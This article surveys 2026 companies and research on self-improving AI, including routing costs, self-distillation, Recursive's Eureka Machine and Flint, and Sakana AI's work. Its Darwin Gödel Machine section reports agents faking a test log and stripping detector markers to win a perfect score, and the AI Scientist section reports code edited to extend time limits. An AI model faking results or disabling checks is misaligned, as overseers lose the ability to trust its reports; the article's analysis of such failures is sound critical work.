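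### Learning from written corrections

A score also carries very little information. If a model fails a task on every attempt, every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. For this reason, Su and colleagues filtered out groups of attempts whose rewards were nearly identical. But a claims handler who rejects a letter often says why, and a program that crashes usually produces an error message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a way to learn from such feedback. Its lead author, Jonas Hübotter, is on Noeri's founding team.

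Distillation means training one model to imitate another. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and pupil, but as teacher it also sees feedback on its earlier answer. Suppose the insurer's agent writes in a letter that a leak "is covered", and a handler comments that the leak began before the policy did. The software shows the model its own draft together with the comment, and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each word. The model might give "covered" a probability of 80% without the comment and 10% with it. Training moves the first number towards the second, so the model is more likely to check the dates next time without a reminder. The greeting and the claim number are equally likely with or without the comment, so their probabilities barely change. Training therefore corrects the part of the letter that was wrong, whereas a single score would have penalised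 the whole letter.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* reports that the teacher improves during training. This comes close to meeting the test for recursion, because the model becomes a better teacher for itself as it improves, though it can't learn more than the feedback contains. The paper also reports that stronger models benefit more from the method. This is a drawback for a company that wants to train small models, which may not interpret a correction well enough to learn from it.

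The same method can work on a single hard problem. The model tries, trains on the feedback and tries again until it finds a solution or the money runs out. This is one form of test-time training, in which a model's parameters change while it is working on a problem. It would be wasteful for a routine claim but could suit a search for a new protein, where one success may justify thousands of failed attempts. Dina reports that Noeri wants its AI to form hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results, and that the company expects smaller models to make such searches affordable. Test-time training leads to continual learning only if the developer keeps what the model learned, because an AI whose changed parameters are discarded is no better at the next problem.

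### The claim about Stanford biology

Choi's claim that a small model beat GPT-5 came from an effort to help the Stanford microbiology and immunology team spend less on OpenAI's models. According to Wheatley, the small model learned to use OpenAI's older models, and Choi and Guestrin were surprised to find they could tune it to outperform GPT-5.

The account gives no score or number of projects, doesn't identify who judged the results, and cites no paper. "Outperform" could mean more correct answers, or answers that the biologists preferred. The account also omits the cost, although saving money was the reason for the work.

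*ToolOrchestra* makes the claim plausible because it describes the same kind of system and reports a similar result. But it doesn't cover the Stanford work. It contains no results from the biology team, and its small model could call GPT-5 itself, while Choi describes a small model that relied on older ones.

A full account would need to include which tools GPT-5 was allowed to use. In Su and colleagues' tests, its score on Humanity's Last Exam ranged from 21.2 to 35.1 depending on its tools, so a small model that scored 30 could have scored above or below GPT-5. The account would also need to include whether the small model was tuned on the same projects it was later tested on, since GPT-5 was not.

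GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and is no longer a leading model. Choi's result, if it holds up, shows that tuning on a narrow job once closed the gap between OpenAI's older models and GPT-5. Whether tuning would close the gap to today's best models depends on how hard the job is. If GPT-5 already got nearly everything right, a stronger model could do little better, and the small tuned model might still be the better buy.

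### When routing pays for itself

Guestrin says companies must choose between paying more for the best model and accepting worse results from a cheaper one. Routing sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it well, which is supposed to spare companies that choice. Whether it saves money depends mainly on how many tasks there are and how many extra mistakes the cheaper model makes.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the insurer's agent handles 100,000 tasks a month. An expensive model costs 30 cents a task and a cheap one costs 3 cents. A small routing model, at 1 cent a task, sends 70% of the work to the cheap model, which makes a mistake on an extra 0.5% of those tasks. Staff spend $10 fixing each mistake. Tuning the system costs $6,000 a month, and a manager spends 40 hours reviewing changes, at $100 an hour.

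| Monthly cost | Expensive model only | With routing |
|---|---|---|
| Routing model | none | $1,000 |
| Cheap model | none | $2,100 |
| Expensive model | $30,000 | $9,000 |
| Extra mistakes (350) | none | $3,500 |
| Tuning | none | $6,000 |
| Review | none | $4,000 |
| Total | $30,000 | $25,600 |

The bill for running models falls by 60%, but the insurer saves only 15% overall. Tuning and review cost $10,000 however many tasks there are, while each task saves 14.4 cents after the cost of mistakes. The break-even point is therefore

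$10,000 / $0.144 ≈ 69,400 tasks a month

Below that, the insurer should keep using the expensive model for everything. At 100,000 tasks, the saving also disappears if the cheap model's extra mistakes rise from 0.5% to just over 1.1%, which the insurer could easily miss without careful measurement.

Falling prices could also erase the savings. If the expensive model's price drops from 30 cents to less than about 24 cents and nothing else changes, routing loses money. Unless the system keeps finding new savings, a customer that signs up to save on today's prices is partly betting that those prices won't fall much.

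The financial case is stronger if training makes the system more accurate as well as cheaper, as it did for Su and colleagues. Their cost difference of 21 cents a question would lower the break-even point to about 48,000 tasks, even without counting the value of fewer mistakes. Smaller companies would need another reason to buy, such as better results on work that no available model does well.

### How the loop can fail

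The most likely problem is a poor measure of success. If the insurer counts how often staff overrule the agent, the agent can improve its record by writing letters that sound more certain, because busy handlers will question fewer of them. To guard against this, *Your AI Can Improve Itself — Or Fool You*, by the AI commentator Bouchard, recommends narrow goals, independent evaluations and a log of changes. For an independent evaluation, the insurer could have experienced staff check a random sample of claims every month without seeing what the agent decided.

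Combining several checks also helps. In the artificial tasks that Su and colleagues made for training, Orchestrator succeeded only if it left the database in the right state, changed the right entries and mentioned the required information. These checks, along with the rule that wrong answers earn nothing, made it hard to score well by taking shortcuts. The trained system was cheaper and more accurate on separate tests, which is reasonable evidence that the measure was sound.

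Even with a good measure, a useless change can look like an improvement by chance. Suppose the system tries 20 useless changes a month and each has a 5% chance of passing the test. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each change that passes must also pass a second test on new claims, the chance that at least one passes both drops to about 5%. The second test takes little extra work, but the insurer has to set aside claims that the system has never used.

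Retraining can also damage what a model already does well. When Li and colleagues trained AgentFlow's planner to imitate transcripts of GPT-4o, a much stronger model, doing the same job, average accuracy on six tests fell from 38.5% to 19.5%. Training the planner on its own attempts raised it to 55.7%. The researchers attribute the drop to the imitation, which taught the planner to reproduce GPT-4o's words but not to recover when a tool returned something unexpected.

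Learning from its own attempts may also help a model keep its old skills. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* reports that its method avoids catastrophic forgetting, probably because the model's own drafts are already close to what it would normally write, so the training doesn't have to change it much. A year of updates at a real company is a harder test than a research experiment, so the insurer should still rerun a fixed set of old claims after every update and keep the previous version in case it needs to go back. Noeri's research on what it calls lightweight updates may help. Such methods often train a small add-on and leave the original parameters alone, so the insurer can undo an update by removing the add-on.

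Some kinds of work produce too little feedback to learn from. If one claim in a thousand involves a houseboat, 100,000 claims include 100 such cases, and staff may correct only two or three. When nobody corrects a claim, the AI may have handled it correctly, or nobody may have read it. Noeri says its AI needs little labelled data, meaning examples that people have marked with the right answer. Written corrections make this more believable, since the AI can learn more from each one than from a score.

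Artificial examples can fill some of the gaps. Su and colleagues had a language model invent databases, tools and tasks in ten fields, and the finished Orchestrator did well on tests that looked quite different. But they threw out any task that language models failed to solve in eight tries, because they couldn't be sure it was valid. This filter is good at removing broken tasks, but it also removes the hardest valid ones. For houseboats, the insurer would do better to pay an expert to go through all 100 claims.

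Finally, the reviewers may stop paying attention. If the first 50 proposals are good, a manager will probably read the next one less carefully. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be in a task like baggage screening. People missed 7% of the target objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, the group reduced the misses by giving people short sessions with many targets and feedback on their performance. A company could copy this by slipping a few deliberately bad changes into the queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they let through. Judging a proposed change is slower and more deliberate than scanning an image, so the remedy might work better or worse than it did in the experiments.

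### What approval does and doesn't guarantee

Having a person approve every change has advantages over letting a system alter itself unseen. The company knows what changed, when it changed and who agreed to it. It can refuse a change that is legal and profitable but that it would be ashamed of, such as replying more slowly to customers who rarely complain. When something goes wrong, it can find the change responsible and reverse it.

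Approval doesn't guarantee that a change is an improvement. The system that proposed the change also writes the explanation the manager sees, which may be mistaken or omit a side effect. The comparison with code review is fair for instructions and tools, since the manager can read the new text and judge it without relying on the explanation. The comparison doesn't hold for a retrained model, because the manager is approving a description of the training data and a set of test results, so the approval is only as reliable as those tests.

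Small losses in accuracy can also add up. A manager who accepts any change that saves money and lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point could lose almost five points over ten approvals, even if each one is reasonable. The insurer can catch this by comparing every new version with the original as well as the previous one.

How much protection approval gives would depend partly on when it happens and what counts as a change. According to Noeri's website, its team runs "every experiment" in production. This could mean that a change affects real customers before anyone approves it, or that the system tests the change on copies of real tasks before requesting approval. If a model trains on corrections every night, a manager could approve each update, which would soon become a habit, or approve the training procedure once and let it run. Approving the procedure once is more practical,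 but nobody would then have approved the model that handles claims the next morning.

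## AI that does AI research: Recursive Superintelligence and Sakana AI

Noeri's customers approve changes to an agent that does their work. Recursive Superintelligence, a startup with offices in San Francisco and London, wants AI to improve AI itself, with much less supervision. DCVC, one of the startup's venture investors, describes the aim on its page *Recursive Superintelligence* as self-improvement "without continuous input from human researchers". Sakana AI has a similar aim but expects to need far less computing power.

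### A $650 million company with about 25 staff

Recursive Superintelligence, now called Recursive, introduced itself on 13 May 2026. It was four months old, had no product and had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent, Alphabet, led the round with the venture firm Greycroft, and the chip designers Nvidia and AMD also invested. The new investors own about 14% of the company if the valuation includes their money, or about 12% if it doesn't.

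Richard Socher, who was chief scientist at the software company Salesforce and founded the search engine You.com, runs Recursive. He has seven co-founders. Yuandong Tian spent more than a decade at Meta's AI research lab, Tim Rocktäschel came from Google DeepMind, and Josh Tobin worked at OpenAI. Alexey Dosovitskiy helped invent the Vision Transformer, a widely used design for models that interpret images. Jeff Clune is known for research on open-ended algorithms, which keep producing new kinds of solutions instead of stopping at one. The other two are Caiming Xiong and Tim Shi.

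Recursive Superintelligence plans to automate AI research first and other sciences later. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* describes the first goal as a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs". The Next Web writes "50,000 doctors", probably meaning PhDs. In its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company calls recursively self-improving AI the fastest path to superintelligence.

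Socher argues that AI can improve itself because AI is code and AI can now write code. His argument leaves out the expense of testing changes. An AI can rewrite a model's code in minutes, but it has to train a model to find out whether the change helped.

### Why the loop costs more in computing than in salaries

Recursive's system, the Eureka Machine, proposes, runs and judges experiments. It follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. If one line produces a better design for a model's memory and another produces a better training schedule, the system can try both together. Before building on an improvement, it checks whether the result is due to chance or reward hacking.

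A hypothetical example shows how this affects a budget. Suppose a GPU, the type of chip used to train most AI models, costs $3 an hour to rent, so a five-minute experiment on one GPU costs 25 cents. A researcher who thinks of ten such experiments a day needs $2.50 of GPU time, far less than a day's salary. An AI that keeps 100 GPUs busy would run 1,200 experiments an hour, and the GPUs would cost about $2.6 million a year, not counting the cost of running the AI.

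Larger experiments cost much more. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a short chunk of text, and the active parameters are those the model uses for each token. Training a model with 2.5 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.5 × 10²³ operations. If each GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, that is about 104,000 GPU-hours, or $312,000. The same money would pay for more than a million of the five-minute experiments. An automated researcher therefore has to test most of its ideas on tiny models, even though the ideas that work there may not work on large ones.

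In July 2026, Recursive agreed to spend $410 million over several years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business (Amazon, 2026). That is 63% of the $650 million it had raised. *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company employs about 25 people. Socher says it cares "less about headcount and more about agent count". The contract comes to more than $16 million per employee, while the whole payroll would be only $25 million a year even if each employee cost $1 million a year.

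Recursive will probably spread the payments over years, so the contract doesn't mean it has already spent 63% of its money. Later funding could cover some of the payments, but the company will need that funding or a product that sells. Forkast reports that Recursive had no customer revenue and that the deal includes no equity, so Amazon isn't accepting shares as payment. Socher expects this to be one of the smallest computing deals Recursive signs in the next few years.

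Jason Bennett, an AWS executive, says in the announcement that running experiments in parallel will turn months of research into days. That works when the experiments are independent. If each one depends on the result of the last, 500 five-minute experiments take about 42 hours, no matter how many GPUs are available. Recursive's system uses each result to choose what to try next, so buying more chips will speed up only part of its work.

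### The June results

Recursive published its first results in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* on 11 June 2026. It chose three tests with clear scores and quick feedback. Lower numbers are better in the first two rows.

| Test | Task | Best earlier result | Recursive's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model possible in five minutes on one GPU | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
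| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 GPU programs | 0.699 (average score) | 0.754 (average score) |

Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The better the model predicts, the fewer bits it needs to store each byte of text, which takes 8 bits uncompressed. In effect, the earlier model could compress text to 11.7% of its original size, and Recursive's to 11.4%.

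The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy created this test as a project in which an agent experiments on its own overnight. When some people compared it to older software that searches automatically for better model designs, Karpathy replied that the older methods were "totally useless by comparison" because his agent could write any code, learn from previous experiments and use the internet (Fortune, 2026). Dozens of people and hundreds of their agents then improved on his result in a public project called autoresearch@home. Recursive compared its result with that project's best solution, which is a harder target than Karpathy's result from a single night.

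The comparison looks careful. Recursive ran the rival solution from ten random starting points and used the same type of chip for both solutions. It also removed some minor reward hacks from the rival solution. Removing them probably made the rival's score slightly worse, but it is fair if Recursive was equally strict with its own solution.

Recursive also gave its system a basic, unoptimised model to start from. The system improved the model from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte, slightly better than the public project's best. Recursive admits that this doesn't prove the system discovered the techniques independently, since its language models may have learned them in training. The system may therefore be better at combining published ideas than at producing new ones. That would still be useful, because human engineers spend much of their time doing the same.

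The NanoGPT result is less impressive than Amazon's announcement makes it sound. Bennett says that Recursive outpaced "years of community-driven optimization" in a few months. But people had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to 79.7 seconds. AI Engineer (2026), which summarises a talk by Socher, counts 83 record-setting contributions to that reduction, so each cut the remaining time by about 4% on average. Recursive added one more record by cutting the time a further 2.8%, which is respectable because later records are harder to set.

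A score of 1 on SOL-ExecBench is the estimated limit of what the hardware can do, so Recursive closed 18% of the remaining gap to that limit. Of the three results, this one has the most obvious use in Recursive's own work. AI models run GPU programs constantly, and faster programs could make every later experiment cheaper.

None of this shows how much Recursive's search method contributed, since ordinary coding agents can also attempt such tasks. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which Prime Intellect, a company that provides computing for AI, had 18 leading models work on a version of the NanoGPT test. Each run used eight GPUs, and some lasted eight days. Prime Intellect did this because it thought the field lacked convincing tests of autonomous research. A good test of the Eureka Machine would compare it with an ordinary agent given the same language model and the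 same number of GPU-hours.

### Flint, a model that AI helped to build

On 21 October, Recursive released its first model, Flint, which writes code and is small enough to run on a laptop. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says that a small team of people and agents built it from scratch in under four months.

Flint is a mixture-of-experts model, which splits its parameters into many groups, or experts, and uses only a few at a time. It has 256 experts and picks six for each token, plus one that it always uses, according to 杨 (2026), in *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布*. As a result, only 2.5 billion of its 40 billion parameters are active for each token, which makes it fast.

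The Eureka Machine worked on the training data, the training methods and the software, among other things. Recursive gives the most detail about three of its contributions to speed:

| Part of the work | Starting point | What the AI found | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 35 billion parameters, 3 billion active | 40 billion parameters, 2.5 billion active | 17% fewer parameters to use for each token |
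| Compression | A standard way of training a model to tolerate compression | An extra stage in which the compressed model learns from the full one | Almost half as many training steps |
| Code that runs the model | Code not specialised for Flint | Programs written for Flint and for particular chips | 55% faster on Nvidia's RTX Spark computers |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* that the 55% figure comes from Nvidia, which owns shares in Recursive and sells the RTX Spark. Constantin also reports Socher's statement that compression shrank the model by 71%. At full precision, 40 billion parameters take up 80 gigabytes, which is too much for most laptops, and the compression reduces this to about 23 gigabytes. The compressed model scores within 0.7 points of the original across Recursive's tests.

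Recursive says that Flint writes more than 125 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro, up to twice as fast as comparable models. It also says that Flint beats other mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on agentic coding tests. 杨 gives Flint's score on one of those tests, SWE-bench Pro v2, as 89.7%. The company still advises users to break complex tasks into smaller ones, because Flint may need more guidance than the larger closed models.

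It is harder to tell how much the people did. Recursive says the Eureka Machine "helped develop nearly every part" of the process behind Flint. Constantin's headline says AI largely built the model, which is a stronger claim, because an AI can help with every part of a project and still do less than half the work. People must at least have decided to build a coding model for laptops and chosen its target benchmarks. They were also unusually experienced, and nobody knows how long the work would have taken them without the Eureka Machine.

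### Did Recursive have "no verifiable results"?

A week before Flint came out, Huxiu's *半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026) said that no company had yet made the recursive self-improvement loop work, and that even Recursive, despite its valuation, had produced no verifiable research results.

The statement about Recursive was already wrong, because the company had released material from its June experiments four months earlier. A NanoChat solution takes five minutes to run on a single GPU. Recursive has since released a whole model, Flint, for outsiders to test. It published Flint's parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use and change them, along with a program for running the model on recent MacBooks.

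Still, these releases consist of things the system produced, and they can confirm only some of what Recursive says:

| Claim | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| The training solution beats the public project's | Run both on the same type of GPU |
| Flint is fast and good at coding | Download it and test it |
| AI found the improvements with little human help | Read a full record of the experiments and of what people told the system |
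| The research process improves with each model | Compare earlier and later versions of the system on a new problem |

Huxiu's broader statement about the loop is easier to defend, since Recursive says it is building a research process that improves with each model. But a small 2025 experiment by Sakana AI and several people who now work at Recursive comes closer to a working loop than Huxiu acknowledges.

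### Sakana AI's lab and how the company pays for it

The Sakana AI RSI Lab, which opened in June 2026, is a research group inside Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded in 2023. The announcement of the lab mentions no new investment, so the lab doesn't belong in a list of 2026 funding rounds.

The parent company has raised roughly $380 million in three main rounds. Lux Capital led the first, a $30 million round in January 2024. Later that year, NEA, Khosla Ventures, Nvidia and several large Japanese banks were among the investors in a second round of about $200 million. In November 2025, the company raised another 20 billion yen (about $135 million) at a valuation of about $2.65 billion, and Google invested in early 2026. Sakana AI also works for paying clients such as the bank MUFG, and in 2024 the Japanese government granted it supercomputer time. Two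 of its investors, NEA and Nvidia, later backed Noeri.

In September, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the Gödel machine, became the company's chief scientific adviser. He will help guide the lab while keeping his other positions, according to Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026). The lab says it aims to create a compounding cycle of discoveries that improve machine intelligence.

### LLM-Squared

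In 2024, Sakana AI and researchers at Oxford and Cambridge used a language model to invent a better way of training language models. The project, called LLM-Squared, dealt with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where one is better than the other. A formula called a loss function scores how the model handles each pair, and training adjusts the model to lower that score. Researchers had previously written these formulas themselves.

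In LLM-Squared, people chose the problem and the test, and a language model wrote new formulas as computer code. Software trained another model with each formula and scored it, and the language model received the scores before writing the next formula. The best formula it found, DiscoPOP, blends two known formulas and shifts between them depending on how strongly the model being trained already favours the better answer.

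### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own code, keeps an archive of its versions. In each round, software picks a version from the archive. That version gets a record of a task it failed and writes a modified copy of itself. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive with its test score, even if that score is lower than its parent's.

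Keeping the weaker versions helps because some changes raise the score only later. A new tool for viewing files might lower the score at first, until a descendant learns to use it well. A system that always continued from its best version would discard the tool before then.

The chance that the software picks a version depends on its score and on how many working copies it has already produced:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + copies)

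For example, a version with a score of 40% and four copies has a weight of 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.054. A version with a score of 30% and no copies has a weight of 0.12 × 1 = 0.12. The software is about twice as likely to pick the weaker version because its potential is still unknown.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a test of coding in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started to produce several solutions and choose between them. These changes also helped when the researchers switched the agent to a different language model.

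Some versions also produced false evidence. In one case, an agent wrote a log showing that a set of tests had passed and reported that it had run them, but it never had. Later steps treated the log as real. The researchers asked the system to fix this problem and scored it with a detector that looked for certain markers in the agent's output. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers could trace what had happened because the archive recorded every change.

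This is more worrying than a mistake, such as the wrong explanation that could mislead the insurer's manager in the earlier example, because here the system disabled the check that was supposed to catch it. The researchers ran their experiments in an isolated environment with limited web access, which restricts the damage but doesn't make the scores more trustworthy.

Many of the people behind this work have moved to Recursive. GV says that four Recursive employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper "alongside Jeff Clune". The paper has only five authors, and one of them, Robert Lange, spoke for Sakana AI at its symposium in October, so GV's four probably include Clune. Either way, most of the five now work at Recursive, and the paper presents one of Sakana's best-known results.

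### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in 2024, covers a larger part of the research process. It generates an idea in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. *Nature* published a paper about the system in March 2026.

Its best-known test came in 2025. Sakana AI submitted three papers by a newer version to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One of the three scored well enough for acceptance, and Sakana AI withdrew it, as planned. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conferences, so the result showed only that AI could sometimes produce a passable paper.

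The 2024 version had done worse in an independent evaluation. Joeran Beel and colleagues found that coding errors ruined five of its twelve experiments, and that it described some well-known ideas as new. During Sakana AI's own tests, when an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. A person reading only the finished paper could easily have missed this.

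### A plan to improve AI with less computing

Sakana AI sets out its plan for the lab in four phases:

1. Build models designed from the start to work as agents.
2. Use them in an AI Scientist that does research from beginning to end.
3. Have agents write, test and verify the code of the models they run on.
4. Spread the technology to countries and institutions that can't afford the largest computing clusters.

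The company departed from this order by building the AI Scientist first, using other companies' models, and is only now starting on the models for phase 1. At the symposium on 26 October 2026, its chief scientist, Takuya Akiba, announced a series of language models, provisionally named Sawara, that Sakana AI will train from scratch. The company expects to release a small one in spring 2027 if all goes well (Sakana AI, 2026). It then wants the AI Scientist to help improve the models.

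This is a change for a company whose chief executive, David Ha, likes to describe foundation models as one of the fastest-depreciating financial assets in history. He told the symposium that Japan needs to be able to build AI from nothing, adapt it to Japanese values and combine it with the best foreign models. Sakana AI already had products for adapting and combining models. The change also has a technical reason, since phase 3 requires access to the models themselves.

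The phase about spreading the technology depends on Sakana AI's claim that self-improvement is possible with modest computing power. Ha argues that scarcity produces intelligence. He once had an AI design a walking robot with limits on its body size and energy use, and it produced a small machine that walked like an insect. Without those limits, it designed a giant robot with no brain that fell over towards the goal. The story is a good example of reward hacking, but it doesn't show that a lab with fewer chips will make better discoveries.

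ShinkaEvolve, a 2025 Sakana AI program that evolves computer code, provides better support. The company says the program solved hard problems after trying only 150 candidates and also found a new formula for balancing the work between experts in models like Flint. Trying fewer candidates reduces computing if each takes the same amount to test, but even 150 would require a lot of computing if testing each one meant training a large model.

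Sakana AI's other example is its ALE-Agent, which came first in a programming contest with 804 human participants. In its announcement, the lab first says the agent relied on "massive inference-time scaling", meaning a lot of computing while it worked on the problem, but later says it won by learning from its failures, "not by burning more inference". The agent may have done both, but then its victory is poor evidence that less computing is needed.

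### How the two approaches compare

| | Recursive | Sakana AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A $410 million contract, with larger ones expected | Few experiments, within a national computing budget |
| Openness | Has released solutions from the June tests and Flint's parameters | Has released ShinkaEvolve's code and promises to publish failures as well as successes |
| What people still do | Choose the goals and benchmarks | Choose the goals and benchmarks |
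| What AI should take over | Finding its own weaknesses and writing its own benchmarks | Writing, testing and verifying the code of its own models |
| Stated safety measures | Checks for reward hacking, and experience in automated safety testing | "Verifiable safeguards" in the self-improvement loops |

The disagreement about computing power may be smaller than it looks. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, so a small lab can do useful research on self-improving agents. Training new models costs more, and Sakana AI is about to start doing that. If its methods turn out to need fewer experiments, Recursive could read about them and use them with far more chips. Publishing openly would then help smaller countries build systems for their own needs, but not catch up with the leaders.

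Both companies also intend to let AI take over some of the judging. GV says Recursive's system learns to write its own benchmarks, and Sakana AI's phase 3 has agents verifying their own code. This makes sense because people can't read the results of thousands of experiments a day. But the faked logs came from a system whose tests people had written and were watching. If an AI writes the test too, a mistake in the test and a mistake in the work can have the same cause, and a high score wouldn't reveal either. People would need to keep some tests that the system can't see or change.

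Both companies' stated safety measures are thin. Recursive's checks for reward hacking mostly protect the quality of its research, and a system could pass all of them while becoming dangerously capable. GV also points to the founders' work on "rainbow teaming", in which an AI invents many different attacks on a model to find its weaknesses. This is useful for testing a finished model, but it doesn't control the process that builds the next one. Sakana AI is more open about failures in its own systems and calls them the central engineering problem, but it doesn't explain in its announcement what the safeguards are, who would verify them or what would make it stop an experiment.

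### Which results are recursive

Only one of these results is known to pass the test for recursion.

| Result | What improved | Did it improve the next round of research? |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive's June tests | Training methods and GPU programs | Not shown |
| Flint | A coding model | Not shown |
| LLM-Squared | A formula for training models | No, the language model writing the formulas stayed the same |
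| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent | Yes, within limits |
| The AI Scientist | Research papers on machine learning | No, people developed the newer versions |

Flint is the easiest to misread. Recursive says that the Eureka Machine's improvements build on one another, which is true in the sense that their speedups multiply. Using 17% fewer parameters per token could make a model about 1.2 times as fast, and code that runs 55% faster would bring the total to almost 1.9 times. But faster code doesn't help the Eureka Machine think of a better design. For Flint to help with that, it would have to do some of the research itself, which is an unlikely role for a model that needs more guidance than its larger rivals.

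The Darwin Gödel Machine has the best evidence that an agent can get better at improving itself. Its agent ended up with higher scores when each new version made the next changes than when the original made all of them. The system also did worse without its archive, when it could only build on the latest version.

That result is limited because people wrote the rules for choosing versions and the language model inside the agent never changed. Coding is also an especially favourable case, because an agent that gets better at fixing other people's code is likely to get better at fixing its own. Coding skill helps less with deciding which experiments are worth running.

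Recursive could run a similar comparison by giving the Eureka Machine a new problem twice, with the same budget, and letting it use its own earlier discoveries only the second time. The effect might be modest at first. If the machine's faster GPU programs made each experiment 20% cheaper, for instance, the same money would pay for 25% more experiments. Recursive employs most of the people who wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, so it knows how to design the test.

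## The other 2026 investments and whether they form one wave

Two other companies each raised more than $1 billion for self-improving AI in 2026, compared with Recursive's $650 million. Several smaller companies in the United States and China also found investors. All these companies plan to improve quite different things.

### The other companies

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and was a main developer of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. On 27 April the company announced a $1.1 billion seed round (a company's first substantial sale of shares). Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round at a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers, Cooley. Google, Nvidia and the British government's Sovereign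 AI Fund also took part, according to Quartz (2026). Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge from its own experience, through agents practising in simulations that he has not described. As in continual learning, the model's parameters would change with experience, but the experience would come from a simulated world instead of a customer's business. A September article in Fortune (2026) about the company's new hires mentions no later round.

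Four well-known Google researchers, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, founded Discovery Loop in August. Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* on 2 December that its first round raised $1.2 billion, up from the figure of about $1 billion in early reports. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and more than 200 individuals joined it. The company's agents work on its own models and computing infrastructure and have completed over 5,000 "automated improvement loops". Dean doesn't define a loop or report how many improved anything. The agents' work is automated AI research, and it could easily be recursive, since better infrastructure makes the next experiment cheaper.

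Mirendil wants to sell automated AI research. Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025 to start it, and on 24 June they announced a $200 million round at a $1 billion valuation, led jointly by Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins. Dina (2026) explains in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* that the large labs use AI to improve AI but forbid their customers to do the same. Mirendil's system would design experiments, evaluate models and run the next round of training for a customer, such as a university biology lab with no machine learning team. This would improve the customer's model, but the process is recursive only if Mirendil also uses the system to improve the system itself.

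Ricursive Intelligence, whose similar name causes some confusion, uses AI to design chips for AI. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, led Google's AlphaChip project. The company raised $300 million in January at a $4 billion valuation. It has since released Ripple-65B Preview, an open-weight coding model related to the private model that runs its chip-design platform. People developed Ripple through a series of small experiments, so it is a tool for a future self-improvement loop but isn't evidence that the loop works.

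Less is public about Inherent and Core Automation. Inherent's core team comes from Google DeepMind, and Core Automation's founder, Jerry Tworek, worked on OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. Huxiu counts both as recursive self-improvement companies but doesn't give an investment amount for either or say which of several technical approaches each has chosen.

The Chinese startups are smaller, and young academics founded most of them. A Tsinghua University assistant professor founded Chaoyan (超衍智能) in June, and it raised nearly 400 million yuan (roughly $60 million) in two rounds within three months. The company wants to build the capacity for discovery into the model instead of adding agents to an existing one. Yuanhuan (元环智能) is working on AI that proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and Xingzhou Wujie (星舟无界) wants to build a system that improves while doing real research and engineering.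 Baidu, the Chinese search company, bought a stake in a fourth startup, Rixingji (日行迹智能), for 1 billion yuan in July. State-backed funds are more prominent in these deals than in the American ones.

### The rounds side by side

| Company | Announced | Sum | Valuation | Kind of self-improvement | Product or result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricursive | January 2026 | $300 million | $4 billion | Chip design for AI | Ripple, a coding model |
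| Ineffable | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | Learning from experience in simulations | None announced |
| Recursive | May 2026 | $650 million | $4.65 billion | Automated AI research | Flint and the June test results |
| Mirendil | June 2026 | $200 million | $1 billion | Automated AI research for customers | None when it raised the money |
| Chaoyan | By October 2026 | About $60 million, in two rounds | Not disclosed | Discovery built into the model | None announced |
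| Noeri | November 2026 | $110 million | Not disclosed | Scaffold improvement, some continual learning | A product, with no named customers |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | Not disclosed | Automated AI research | Early results shared with a few companies |
| Sakana AI | November 2025 | About $135 million | $2.65 billion | Automated AI research | The AI Scientist, the Darwin Gödel Machine |

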